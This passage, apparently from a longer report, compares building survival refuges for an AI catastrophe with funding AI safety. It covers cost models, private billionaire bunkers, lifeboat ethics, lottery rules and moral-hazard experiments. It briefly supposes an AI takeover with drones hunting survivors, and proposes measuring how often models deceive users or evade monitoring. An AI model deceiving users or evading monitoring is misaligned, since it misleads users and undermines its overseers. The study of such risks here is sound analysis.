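These are Beckstead's three conditions in numerical form, with *S* added to exclude overkill and underkill catastrophes. Suppose that building and running a refuge costs $300 million, which is within Turchin and Green's range for a rebuilt submarine. Suppose also that *C* is 10 per cent, *S* 5 per cent, *R* 30 per cent and *D* 5 per cent. These inputs are illustrations, not estimates. The refuge then raises the chance of recovery by

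0.10 × 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.000075, or 0.0075 percentage points

If the same $300 million spent on AI safety cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 9.9 per cent, it would do about 13 times as much as the refuge (0.1 ÷ 0.0075). Prevention would also save people alive today, nearly all of whom would be outside the refuge.

This comparison treats avoiding a catastrophe and recovering from one as equally good for the long run. It overstates prevention's advantage in one way, because people would recover from some catastrophes without help. If they would recover from half of them, prevention's long-run advantage falls from 13 times to about 7. But a partial recovery leaves much permanently lost. Suppose, still assuming unaided recovery from half of catastrophes, that a recovered future were worth half as much as an undamaged one. Preventing a catastrophe would then gain, on average, three-quarters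 of the value of an undamaged future, while each extra recovery would gain half, and prevention's advantage would rise to 20 times.

### Which assumptions would reverse the result

The table changes one input at a time and shows where a refuge would draw level with prevention.

| Input | Value in the example | Value at which the refuge draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe (*C*) | 10% | None |
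| Survivable, but recovery in doubt (*S*) | 5% | 67% |
| Refuge survives (*R*) | 30% | None: at 100%, prevention still does 4 times more |
| Refuge makes the difference (*D*) | 5% | 67% |
| Cost of the refuge | $300 million | $22.5 million |
| Risk that $300 million of prevention removes | 0.1 points | 0.0075 points |

Better hiding places alone therefore can't reverse the result. Nor can a greater danger from AI, which would probably make prevention more valuable too.

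If *S* and *D* were both 20 per cent, the refuge would add 0.12 points and narrowly beat prevention. Each change is fourfold, which is small compared with the disagreements about what an AI would do after a takeover. If the inputs were instead more pessimistic, with *R* at 5 per cent and *D* at 1 per cent, prevention would do 400 times as much as the refuge.

The inputs also depend on one another. A refuge is most likely to survive a mild catastrophe, but many people outside it would survive too, so it would make less difference. An estimate that raises *R* by assuming a milder catastrophe should therefore lower *D*.

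### Why Open Philanthropy decided against shelters

Beckstead's published paper says refuges would have an "unimpressive" cost per life saved, but might have an impressive cost per future generation allowed to exist. It gives no figure for either. Beckstead had earlier spent 32 hours reviewing shelters for the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery* (2014), Open Philanthropy found that review's pessimistic conclusion persuasive.

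One reason was that many people already have some protection, in government bunkers, private shelters, submarines or remote places. This lowers *D* in the formula, because a new refuge is less likely to contain the survivors who matter. The other reason was that very few threats would kill everyone except people in a bunker, which makes *S* small. The only plausible candidate was an engineered pandemic, and Open Philanthropy thought there were better ways to deal with that.

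Both reasons still apply, but the existing places are less reassuring against AI than against a pandemic, because an AI could look up where many of them are. A well-hidden new refuge might therefore have a higher *D* than Open Philanthropy assumed. The review, like Beckstead's later paper, also left out scenarios in which the AI breaks down or a society wrecks itself in an emergency shutdown.

### How much a dollar of AI safety buys

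Supporters of refuges can reply that prevention's effect per dollar is itself unknown. One study illustrates this by comparing AI safety with resilient foods, such as mushrooms and seaweed, which people could produce with little sunlight after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption.

In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) start with about 500 safety researchers, each costing about $6 million over a career. They estimate that doubling the total amount of safety work would prevent between 0.1 and 10 per cent of bad outcomes, with an average of 3 per cent.

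Doubling the work would cost about $3 billion (500 × $6 million), so $300 million would pay for a tenth of that increase. The results below are for a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and an equal benefit from each researcher.

| Bad outcomes prevented by doubling the work | Risk removed by $300 million | Compared with the example refuge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 points | The refuge does 7.5 times more |
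| 3% | 0.03 points | Prevention does 4 times more |
| 10% | 0.1 points | Prevention does 13 times more |

The figure of 13 therefore corresponds to the optimistic end of this range. Denkenberger and colleagues also expect each new researcher to draw others into the field, for an average total of 2.3 researchers. This would more than double all three figures for prevention, although the extra researchers would also need salaries.

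Their comparison strongly favours resilient foods. They ran a computer model thousands of times, drawing each uncertain number at random from a range, and estimated how much each dollar spent would improve humanity's long-term prospects. They used two sets of inputs, one partly from a survey of researchers on global catastrophes and one from Sandberg.

| Money for resilient foods | Confidence that it beats AI safety (survey inputs) | Confidence that it beats AI safety (Sandberg's inputs) |
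|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 98% | 99% |
| The 100-millionth dollar | 84% | 93% |

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Only 8 of the 32 researchers answered the survey. Four of the replies came from people affiliated with ALLFED, the organisation that ran the survey and promotes resilient foods, and two came from the paper's authors. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the results. They also consider uncertainty about the far future larger than any uncertainty within the model.

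The results show that preparing for a catastrophe can compete with prevention on cost-effectiveness when the preparation is cheap, few people have funded it and it would help most survivors. They don't carry over to refuges, because a refuge serves only the people inside it, whereas research on resilient foods might help feed billions of people in a disaster that leaves most industry working.

A companion study deals with the loss of electricity and industry, which is closer to the aftermath of an emergency shutdown. In *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) estimate a 50 to 88 per cent chance that spending $40 million on planning would be more cost-effective than spending on AI safety. They still conclude that AI safety is more important overall and deserves more money in total. Both can be true because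 the first few million dollars in a neglected field can do a lot of good even if the field should stay small.

### Diminishing returns

Prevention should become less effective per dollar as spending on it grows, because people fund the best projects first. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. On that assumption, if spending $300 million on prevention now lowers risk by 0.1 percentage points, prevention would remain more cost-effective than the example refuge until total spending on it had grown about 13-fold.

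Spending on AI safety has been growing quickly, so that point may not be far away. Denkenberger and colleagues put spending at about $10 million a year in 2022. Shulman and Thornley put it at less than $100 million a year, based on an estimate for 2020. Both figures are now well out of date.

Shulman and Thornley give another reason for diminishing returns. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of escaping, and an escape has a 10 per cent chance of ending civilisation, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of an escape reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. Better monitoring that halves the chance of disaster after an escape would also reduce it by 0.5 points on its own, but by only 0.25 points once the laboratories are safer. Refuges lose value in the same way, because successful prevention makes it less likely that anyone will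 need one.

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg make the most general argument against spending everything on prevention. They describe three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough for some people to survive and rebuild. Humanity dies out only if all three fail, so the chance of extinction is the product of the three chances of failure, and halving any one of them halves the total. They conclude that spending significant amounts on every layer is usually best.

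This is a good argument for spending something on resilience, but it doesn't favour any particular way of improving it. In the worked example, $300 million of prevention removes 1 per cent of the risk of catastrophe (0.1 points out of 10). The refuge removes only about 0.075 per cent of the risk that a catastrophe becomes permanent (0.05 × 0.30 × 0.05). Food reserves or spare transformers might reduce that second risk far more for the same money. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' argument also covers only extinction. Preventing a catastrophe also saves people who would have died even if humanity survived.

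### Sharing the cost with other disasters

A refuge built with AI in mind might also protect people from a pandemic or a nuclear war. The chances of catastrophe in the table below are the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, which Shulman and Thornley also use. The other inputs are illustrative.

| Threat | *C* | *S* | *R* | *D* | Added chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
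| AI | 10% | 5% | 30% | 5% | 0.0075 points |
| Engineered pandemic | 3% | 20% | 80% | 10% | 0.048 points |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 2% | 80% | 5% | 0.004 points |

The total is about 0.06 points, which reduces prevention's advantage from 13 times to less than 2. Pandemics account for four-fifths of it, so a refuge might be worth building even if it did nothing against AI.

However, the same refuge may not suit all three threats. A pandemic refuge needs clean air and occupants, but it doesn't need to be hidden from satellites. Hiding it from an AI would raise the cost and might make it harder for the occupants to help other survivors. The fair comparison for a pandemic refuge is also with spending on pandemic prevention, not on AI safety.

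Ord's figures also cover a whole century, and few refuges would last that long without rebuilding. If the danger were spread evenly over the century, a refuge that lasted 20 years would be there for only about a fifth of it, which would reduce its value by about four-fifths. A refuge against AI would lose less of its value if most of the danger came in the next two decades.

### The price of a pathogen-proof shelter

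The cheapest recent designs are far simpler than an underground refuge. Horn's *Last Line of Defense* describes a shelter against mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of ordinary life's molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise these bacteria, which might also have few natural predators.

The shelter is an inflatable plastic bubble inside a larger building such as a garage or warehouse. Fans push in air through several high-grade filters in a row and keep the pressure inside higher than outside, so that air leaks out and not in. Horn works out how good the filters must be in three steps:

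1. Four people use up to about 100,000 cubic metres of air a year, on a cautious estimate.
2. If each cubic metre contains 10 million microbes, as in the worst dust storms, the filters face about a trillion microbes.
3. To keep the chance that even one gets through to 1 per cent, the filters must pass fewer than one in 100 trillion.

In tests at Los Alamos, plutonium dust filters used in series let through about one particle in a trillion on average, and one in 10 billion at worst. Horn expects that adding more filters would close the gap, but nobody has shown this in a working shelter.

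| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Filters and ducts | $3,900 |
| Plastic bubble | $10,300 |
| Sterile water supply, without a well | $4,000 |
| Waste system | $2,000 |
| Solar power and batteries in a sunny place | $12,000 |
| A year's food for six | $7,200 |
| Protective suit | $2,000 |
| Equipment for disinfecting the airlock | $5,000 |
| **Total** | **$46,400** |

That is $7,733 each for six people, not counting labour. Horn expects the first commercial version, which covers only the first four items, to sell for $39,000 and hold up to four people. Adding the remaining items would raise the price to about $15,700 a person.

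At $7,733 each, the materials for 100 people would cost less than $1 million, far below the $22.5 million at which the example refuge would be as cost-effective as prevention. But the bubble offers much less protection than the refuge, because it can't hide its occupants or stop a drone, and it holds food for only a year. It would help if an AI released a pathogen and then broke down, or if people stopped the AI soon afterwards. It would be little use against the drones that hunt survivors in *AI 2027*.

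Even for cheap shelters, materials for 330 million Americans would cost about $2.6 trillion, more than six times the upper limit for Shulman and Thornley's whole prevention package. Horn, who has started a company to make the shelters, still thinks most effort should go into preventing a catastrophe with mirror bacteria.

### How much future generations count

The case for a small refuge is very weak if only people alive today matter. In the worked example, a refuge for 100 people has a 0.15 per cent chance of getting through a catastrophe that leaves recovery in doubt (0.10 × 0.05 × 0.30). Even if all 100 would otherwise have died, it saves an average of 0.15 lives for $300 million, or $2 billion a life. Cutting the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves an average of 5 million lives for the same money, or $60 a life. Denkenberger and colleagues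 estimate that AI safety costs $16 to $12,000 per life saved. The top of that range is well above $60 but still far below $2 billion.

Shulman and Thornley therefore call refuges "pure longtermist goods", meaning things that do little for people alive now but improve humanity's long-term prospects. They would persuade citizens to care more about the distant future and then have the government spend what citizens were willing to pay, rather than tax people heavily to build refuges. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, enough for five refuges like the one in the example.

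People's views on this depend partly on what they are asked to consider. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 per cent of respondents judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Respondents didn't have to pay anything, though, so the results don't show that people would pay $5 a year.

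Valuing future generations greatly strengthens the case for refuges, but only up to a point. If only present lives count, prevention does about 33 million times as much good as the refuge in the example (5 million lives against 0.15). If the future matters far more than the present, prevention does about 13 times as much good, because the chance that humanity has a good future then matters most. Giving the future even more weight can't lower that ratio further, since prevention protects future generations too. Someone who cares enormously about the distant future would still need a higher *S* or *D*, a cheaper refuge or a lower estimate of what prevention achieves to prefer the refuge.

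Food reserves and backup power could keep millions of people alive after a shutdown, so they may be worth buying even for a government that gives no weight to people who don't yet exist.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

Denkenberger and colleagues' range for prevention's effect per dollar spans a factor of 100, so this effect may be the best thing to study first. AI companies could train similar models with different amounts of safety work, and outside testers could count how often each model deceived its users or evaded monitoring. If doubling the work barely reduced these failures, the lower end of the range would look more likely. Such tests would be only a rough guide to much more capable systems, and they would not measure the benefits of better laws.

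Trials could also help estimate *R* and *D*. A search for mock shelters would give a rough idea of *R*. To estimate *D*, researchers could give one group of volunteers the training and equipment of a refuge, and leave a similar group with what ordinary survivors might find. After both groups had spent a year without outside help, the researchers could compare how much food each had grown and which machines still worked. If the groups did about equally well, a refuge would probably make little difference unless its occupants were nearly the only survivors.

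The cheapest study would be a better forecasting survey. Besides the usual questions about catastrophe and extinction, organisers could ask for the chance that between 5,000 and 100,000 people survive, and whether the AI would still be running ten years later. The answers would be guesses, but organisers could use them to estimate *S*. If *S* were below 1 per cent, a $300 million refuge could not match prevention in the worked example, even if it were certain to survive and make the difference.

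## Private bunkers and who gets to survive

People who build shelters with their own money don't have to show that the money would do less good elsewhere. Several well-known technologists own places where they could shelter during a disaster, and newspapers often portray these owners as AI's creators preparing to flee their own products. Most of these stories trace back to a small number of remarks and planning documents, few of which are about AI.

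### What the records and first-hand statements show

The best-documented shelter belongs to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Wired reported, based on planning documents, that his ranch on the Hawaiian island of Kauai would have a 5,000-square-foot underground shelter with its own energy and food supplies and a metal door filled with concrete (Stacy, 2026, *THE BUNKER CLASS*). Zuckerberg called it a "little shelter" and denied that it was a doomsday bunker (Harrison Dupré, *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*).

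Ron Hubbard, who runs a shelter company in Texas, says he designed the shelter. He told Baxter, in *Apocalypse now?*, that it covers about 2,000 square feet, costs $2 million at most and appears on the plans as a "storm shelter". Hubbard did only the design and engineering, so the finished shelter may differ from his drawings. Talk of a "vast underground city" came from anonymous workers, and Fortune (2024) reports that different crews on the project were barred from speaking to one another.

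Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told The New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks and potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, and that he could fly to land he owned at Big Sur in California. The disasters he mentioned were a laboratory-made virus, an attack by AI and a nuclear war over resources. According to *Конец света по подписке. Бесплатная версия доступна всем, премиальная — миллиардерам* (Antipov, 2026), he told Vanity Fair in October 2026 that his ranch could run without outside utilities but denied having a bunker with weapons on the walls. He gave the Covid pandemic as one reason for his caution.

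Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, has been a New Zealand citizen since 2011. He bought 193 hectares near Wanaka in 2015, according to *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. RTÉ reports that he applied to build accommodation for himself and guests, set into the hills. The local council refused the application in 2022 because of the project's effect on the landscape. Journalists call the design "bunker-like", but a wealthy person might also want a lodge like that for holidays.

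Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, told The New Yorker he guessed that "fifty-plus percent" of his fellow Silicon Valley billionaires had some kind of "apocalypse insurance". He compared getting this insurance to buying a holiday home, so his figure may include many houses without bunkers.

The remark most directly about AI is also the least certain. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI". He intended the bunker to protect the company's key scientists and said that entering it would be optional. In Hao's account, part of the worry was that governments would fight over the technology. Neither Sutskever nor OpenAI responded when Fortune (2025) asked about the remark, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI built a bunker.

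### How old remarks became news in late 2026

In late November 2026 the German magazine Der Spiegel brought many of these stories together in an article about the "princes" of AI, which other outlets quickly summarised. РБК's *Spiegel рассказал, как «князья ИИ» готовятся к концу света* (2026), published on 27 November, says Altman is stocking up on weapons, gold and medicines, but Life.ru's *Spiegel раскрыл, как «ИИ-князья» из Кремниевой долины готовятся к апокалипсису* (2026), published a day later, dates the list to 2016. The German newspaper Bild ran a similar story, which Lenta.ru's *Появились данные о подготовке миллиардеров со всего мира к апокалипсису* (2026) retold on 6 December with several changes to the original facts.

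| Subject | Earlier evidence | Lenta.ru's version |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | An estate costing more than $270 million, including land; a shelter costing $2 million at most, according to its designer | A $300 million bunker |
| Altman's supplies | A list Altman gave in 2016 | A similar "go bag" that belongs to Thiel |
| Flight to New Zealand | An escape plan that Thiel once described to Altman, according to RTÉ | Thiel and Altman plan to fly there together |
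| Silicon Valley | Hoffman's guess about fellow billionaires | Nearly half of its entrepreneurs have built shelters |

The late-2026 coverage is therefore poor evidence that AI leaders have recently become more frightened. According to 虎嗅网, the Wall Street Journal reported that some of Anthropic's early employees were thinking of buying remote land in case AI went wrong. That would be better evidence, though not as strong as an actual purchase.

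### Whether private shelters would help anyone rebuild

Hubbard told Baxter that many of his wealthy clients spend no more than half a million dollars on a bunker. That buys eight or nine rooms, including two bedrooms, a generator room and a decontamination room. More elaborate models can supply filtered air for 30 days.

Zuckerberg's estate is much better equipped. Antipov reports that it will have its own water, energy and farmland and house more than 100 people, but most of them would live above ground. Its shelter would hold about 28 people if Wired's figure is right, or 11 if Hubbard's is, assuming 2.5-metre ceilings and the same 42 cubic metres per person as the compact shelter described earlier.

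| | Typical private bunker | Zuckerberg's estate | Rough need for a small self-supporting community |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One family | Over 100, with perhaps 11–28 underground | About 400, to maintain 20 basic trades |
| Supplies | Weeks, or longer with enough food | Farmland, water and energy | Food until the first harvest, then seeds, tools and spare parts |
| Skills | Whatever the family knows | Depends on which staff get in | About 60 specialists, with apprentices |

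The people most useful for rebuilding would probably be the estate's farm workers, mechanics and electricians, not its owner. Whether they and their families would have places in the bunker matters more for recovery than the thickness of its door. Altman's list would help someone through a few bad months, but it also lacks supplies for rebuilding, such as seeds, machine tools and manuals.

The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff told Baxter that preparing for disaster is "a team sport", because neighbours who are not surviving will try to get in. A group of rich investors had once consulted him about their bunkers and asked how to keep guards loyal once money was worthless. They considered putting combination locks on the food and making the guards wear disciplinary collars. People who expect to need such measures are planning for a siege, and a group held together that way would be unlikely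 to rebuild much.

Private bunkers could still save their occupants from an epidemic or a few weeks of violence. They would do little against an AI that hunted survivors, particularly since planning files and news stories reveal the locations of the most famous ones. In an emergency shutdown, the ranch's farmland and independent power would probably be more useful than its shelter, if the owner shared them with the rest of Kauai.

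### Profiting from a risk and escaping it

虎嗅网 accuses AI leaders of asking the public to accept risks while quietly arranging their own escape. Its main example is Altman's argument, which Reuters reported on 4 October 2026, that society must tolerate some hacking, fraud and misuse to gain AI's benefits. The risks and the escape in this example don't match well, because a ranch at Big Sur offers no protection against fraud. In *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, Rushkoff makes the broader charge that the very rich hope to earn enough money to protect themselves from the damage they cause by earning it.

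A simple calculation shows how an escape route could affect a selfish decision. Suppose a company head would gain *G* by moving faster, at the price of an added risk *r* of a catastrophe that kills everyone outside shelters. The head values staying alive at *L*, and believes a shelter would work with probability *s*. Moving faster then looks worthwhile as long as

*r* × (1 − *s*) × *L* < *G*

The shelter therefore multiplies the risk that the head will accept by 1 ÷ (1 − *s*), where *s* is the chance the head gives the shelter of working. If that chance is 5 per cent, the acceptable risk rises by about 5 per cent. At 50 per cent it doubles, and at 90 per cent it rises tenfold. The effect depends on what the head believes, so even a useless bunker could distort the judgement of someone who trusted it.

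Nobody has measured what these owners believe. Altman told a Wall Street Journal conference in 2023 that such preparations wouldn't help if AGI went wrong. If he meant it, his ranch gives him almost no reason to be less careful about a hostile AI, though it might make him less worried about an epidemic or a long power cut.

The calculation also shows that most of the conflict of interest exists without any bunker. A company head with no shelter would risk one life for a large personal gain, while billions of other people would risk theirs without having a say. Persuading Altman to sell the ranch would barely reduce this conflict. Requiring outside testing and giving an independent body the power to refuse dangerous releases would help much more, because the final decision would no longer belong to people whose fortunes depend on it.

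### Defences of private shelters

Defenders of private bunkers say that private spending takes no money from public shelters. That is mostly true of public budgets, since a billionaire who gave up a bunker would not necessarily spend the money on a town's food reserve. Baxter worries that rich people with private fortresses have less incentive to support public shelters, but offers no measurements.

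However, private projects can deprive their neighbours of other things, such as access to land. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, bought 15,000 hectares in Sweden without saying why. Local people learned of the purchase when hunters lost the use of the land, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Miliarderzy z Doliny Krzemowej inwestują w coś bardzo tradycyjnego. Wrze od spekulacji* (2026). Shelter builders also have limited capacity. Hubbard's factory already has a waiting list, and in a crisis rich buyers could outbid towns for its output.

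The argument that any survivors are better than none is persuasive only if nearly everyone else dies. Even then, one family would be far too few people to continue the species. The argument supports building a refuge for a mixed community, or many shelters whose occupants could find one another afterwards. It does little to justify spending half a million dollars on a single household, when the same sum would buy materials for about 32 places in Horn's filtered bubbles.

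Supporters also say, rightly, that buying insurance doesn't mean wishing for a fire. AI companies have been rehearsing for a cyberattack that shuts down banks, power and water, and Antipov reports OpenAI's reply that preparing for an emergency does not mean accepting that it will happen. But ordinary insurers charge more when a customer takes more risk, and they can refuse to pay someone who started the fire, while a bunker has neither safeguard. A bunker owner is more like a factory owner who stores explosives in a crowded street and buys the only fireproof house there. The neighbours have good reason to demand an inspection, even without assuming that the owner wants an explosion.

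### Hardin's lifeboat

*Lifeboat Ethics* (1974), by the ecologist Garrett Hardin, is the best-known defence of turning people away. Hardin imagined a boat with 50 people aboard and room for 60, surrounded by 100 swimmers. Taking everyone would sink the boat, while taking ten would use up the safety margin and still leave those aboard to choose which ten. Hardin preferred to admit nobody, and suggested that anyone who felt guilty should give up their own seat.

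Hardin used the lifeboat comparison to argue against food aid and immigration, where it is weak. William Murdoch and Allan Oaten replied in 1975 that rich and poor countries are not separate boats, because what rich countries do affects how many people elsewhere go hungry. They added that birth rates tend to fall as living conditions improve, so aid need not lead to ever larger famines. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *Lifeboat Earth* (1975), distinguished boats that have enough for everyone from boats that don't. If there is enough, people who let others die by withholding supplies can't plead necessity.

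Hardin's lifeboat analogy fits a sealed refuge better than it fits a country. If a refuge holds a year's food for 100 people and lets in 50 more, the food will last 243 days. The occupants might be justified in keeping the door shut.

But the comparison holds only after the catastrophe has begun. Before then, people can still build more boats and slow the ship. AI developers also differ from Hardin's passengers because they are helping to steer. After the American ship *William Brown* hit an iceberg, sailors in an overloaded boat threw more than a dozen passengers into the sea. At the 1842 trial of one of the sailors, Alexander Holmes, the judge said that sailors who were not needed to work the boat should have been sacrificed before any passenger, and that passengers should have drawn lots. By that reasoning, the people who built a runaway AI would have a weaker claim to a place in a refuge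 than the public, unless the survivors needed their skills.

### Choosing by money, office, skill or lot

| Rule | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Buyers pay for the refuge, and prices reveal how worried they are | Money is a poor guide to need or usefulness, and those who profited from the risk could outbid others |
| Office | Keeps a lawful chain of command, as government bunkers aimed to do | Officials may have no state left to run and few practical skills |
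| Useful skills | Gives the best chance of rebuilding | Judges may favour people like themselves |
| Lottery | Gives everyone an equal chance and is hard to corrupt if outsiders watch the draw | May leave out essential trades |

A pure lottery could leave a refuge without a doctor. About one American adult in 250 is a doctor, so if organisers drew 150 adults at random, the chance of getting none would be 0.996¹⁵⁰, or about 55 per cent.

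Choosing by merit has a bad record too. In the early 1960s a kidney centre in Seattle had far more patients than dialysis machines, and a committee of mostly laypeople decided who would be treated. They considered income, education, marriage and church attendance, and critics accused them of rewarding people for being respectable. In 1972 Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for nearly everyone who needed it. Governments could similarly avoid choosing who benefits from food reserves and backup power, which can serve whole populations, but they would still have to choose who gets into a refuge with 150 places.

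The FTX Foundation's reported plan to buy the Pacific island country of Nauru would have added another rule for choosing survivors, membership of a movement. The foundation was the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022. In a 2023 lawsuit, FTX's new managers quoted a memo between a foundation officer and Gabriel Bankman-Fried, the brother of FTX's founder. The memo proposed a shelter on Nauru to ensure that "most EAs" (effective altruists) survived an event in which between 50 and 99.99 per cent of people die.

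Without the shelter, some 4 billion people would survive if 50 per cent died, and about 800,000 would survive if 99.99 per cent died. It is hard to see why any additional survivors should come from one movement. Some effective altruists objected that the plan implied their lives were worth more than other people's. Nauru would also make a poor refuge because it has little farmland and imports most of its food. About 12,000 people already live there, and a purchase would have treated their country as a site for the shelter.

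### What a fair public refuge would require

The fairest workable rule combines skills with a lottery. Organisers would publish how many people the refuge needed in each trade and the standard applicants had to meet, then draw lots among everyone who qualified. Machinists and midwives would have better odds than most people, which is fair only if their skills are meant to help survivors outside as well. Organisers could reduce the inequality by choosing some untrained people by lot and teaching them a trade, but the training might take five years, so it would have to begin long before any warning.

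Families would complicate the draw. If 60 specialists brought an average of one and a half relatives each, the group would fill a refuge for 150. Some specialists might refuse to come without their relatives, just as Tip O'Neill lost interest in the Greenbrier. A larger refuge would ease the problem but would be harder to hide.

Nobody should get a place by paying for the refuge or by running an AI company. AI executives could enter the draw for places like anyone else, but reserving places for them would give them the private escape route that critics object to. Donors could pay for the building, but they too would have to enter the draw to get a place. The government would also need the consent of people living nearby, and should store seeds and tools for them outside the sealed area.

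Planners could publish the refuge's rules but keep its location secret. A small group of auditors from outside the government could inspect the site and watch the lottery for places. The rules should also set in advance how many latecomers the refuge will accept. If planners stored food for 200 people but drew lots for only 150 places, the occupants could take in 50 latecomers without running out of food sooner than planned.

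## Does visible preparation weaken prevention?

A public refuge with published rules and an open lottery would attract attention, and critics worry that this attention would weaken efforts to prevent a loss of control. People might feel safer and accept more risk (moral hazard), or they might decide that disaster is coming whatever anyone does (fatalism). Supporters of refuges can reply that a government building shelters against AI would make the danger vivid and lead more people to demand prevention. *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (2015) calls a similar idea about climate change the "Risk Salience Hypothesis".

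| Effect of hearing about a refuge | How bad a loss of control seems | Belief that prevention can work | Support for prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral hazard | Less bad | Unchanged | Falls |
| Fatalism | As bad or worse | Falls | Falls |
| Risk salience | Worse | Unchanged or rises | Rises |

Researchers who asked only about support for prevention could not tell moral hazard from fatalism. They could also miss both effects, because average support would stay the same if news of a refuge relaxed one person in ten and alarmed another one in ten.

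### Experiments on geoengineering

The best-measured comparison is solar geoengineering, cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away, for example with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. Like a refuge, it is a backup that would limit the damage if prevention failed. Many climate scientists have feared that talking about it would make people less willing to cut emissions.

*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) reports one of the most careful tests. Its 2,284 American participants read three short texts and earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about them. One group read about geoengineering, another about ordinary ways to cut emissions and a third about racism. Everyone also read about abortion and gene editing, to hide the study's purpose. Participants could then keep their earnings or give them to a climate charity or one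 of two other charities. They could also click on real petitions.

| Outcome | Geoengineering text | Emissions text | Racism text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate charity | 15.4% | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.3% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Support for a carbon tax, from 1 to 5 | 3.71 | 3.81 | 3.80 |
| Intention to reduce own emissions, from 1 to 5 | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.29 |

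Reading about geoengineering made no statistically significant difference to any of these. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also tested how large an effect they could rule out, and concluded that any change in the share of people giving to the climate charity was smaller than 5 percentage points. But only about 15 per cent gave in the first place, so they could have missed a fall of nearly a third in the number of donors.

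*Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, by Merk and Wagner, reports three experiments in which about 340,000 people saw Facebook advertisements for an American environmental group. Balanced messages about geoengineering attracted about as many "likes" for the group as ordinary climate messages did. But among liberals, 2.06 per cent signed up for the group's newsletter after an ordinary message about cutting emissions, and only 0.89 per cent did so after a message that described geoengineering, told them not to be distracted by it and asked for the same help with cutting emissions. The longer message may simply have been a worse advertisement, and it did not reduce likes, but warning people not to let a backup distract them may itself distract them.

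How people describe a backup can also affect support for prevention. Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, found that some descriptions of geoengineering reduced support for cutting emissions among conservatives and other Americans. According to SRM360's *Mitigation Displacement*, a 2024 review, support fell only when the text called geoengineering a "great solution" that left little more to do.

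There seems to be no meta-analysis that pools these experiments. SRM360's review concludes that learning about geoengineering does not, on average, change people's support for emissions cuts, and that some studies find an increase. SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* reports an informal survey from November 2025 in which 29 experts differed widely on whether geoengineering would slow or speed up emissions cuts in practice.

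Adapting to climate change, such as by building flood barriers, is closer to storing food or spare transformers, because it reduces the harm without addressing the cause. *Climate Adaptation and Climate Mitigation Do Not Undermine Each Other* (Urban, Vačkářová and Badura, 2020) reports five experiments with 4,800 people in four countries and found no evidence that adaptation or mitigation weakened the other.

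These results apply only partly to refuges. Geoengineering and flood barriers could protect whole populations, whereas a refuge for 150 people gives almost nobody a reason to feel safe. Refuges should therefore create less moral hazard among the public. They could create more fatalism, because a sealed shelter suggests that its builders expect a catastrophe.

### Helmets, masks and cars

Researchers have studied a similar worry, called risk compensation, that safety equipment can lead people to take more risks. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether cyclists take more risks when they wear helmets. Eighteen did not support the idea, three had mixed results and two supported it.

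*Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (2020) argues that the idea of risk compensation has done more harm than the behaviour itself, by delaying useful measures. It cites reviews of helmets, HPV vaccination and drugs that prevent HIV infection. It also examines six randomised trials of face masks, covering 2,042 households, student residences and pilgrims' tents. People given masks did not wash their hands less, and in two trials they reported washing them more.

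Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. In a trial that compares an HIV drug with a placebo, participants normally don't know which they are taking. If feeling protected made people careless, it would do so in both groups, and comparing them would not reveal the effect. *Risk compensation in times of COVID-19* calls the evidence on masks inconclusive, and results for car safety systems are mixed.

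In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) attached an eye-tracking device to either a helmet or a baseball cap and asked people to wear it during a task on which a helmet had no bearing. Those wearing the helmet took more risks. If that result is right, a symbol of safety can change behaviour without protecting anyone. This matters for refuges because most people who hear about one will never enter it. But it is a single laboratory experiment, and most studies of real cyclists suggest the opposite.

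### The argument over nuclear shelters

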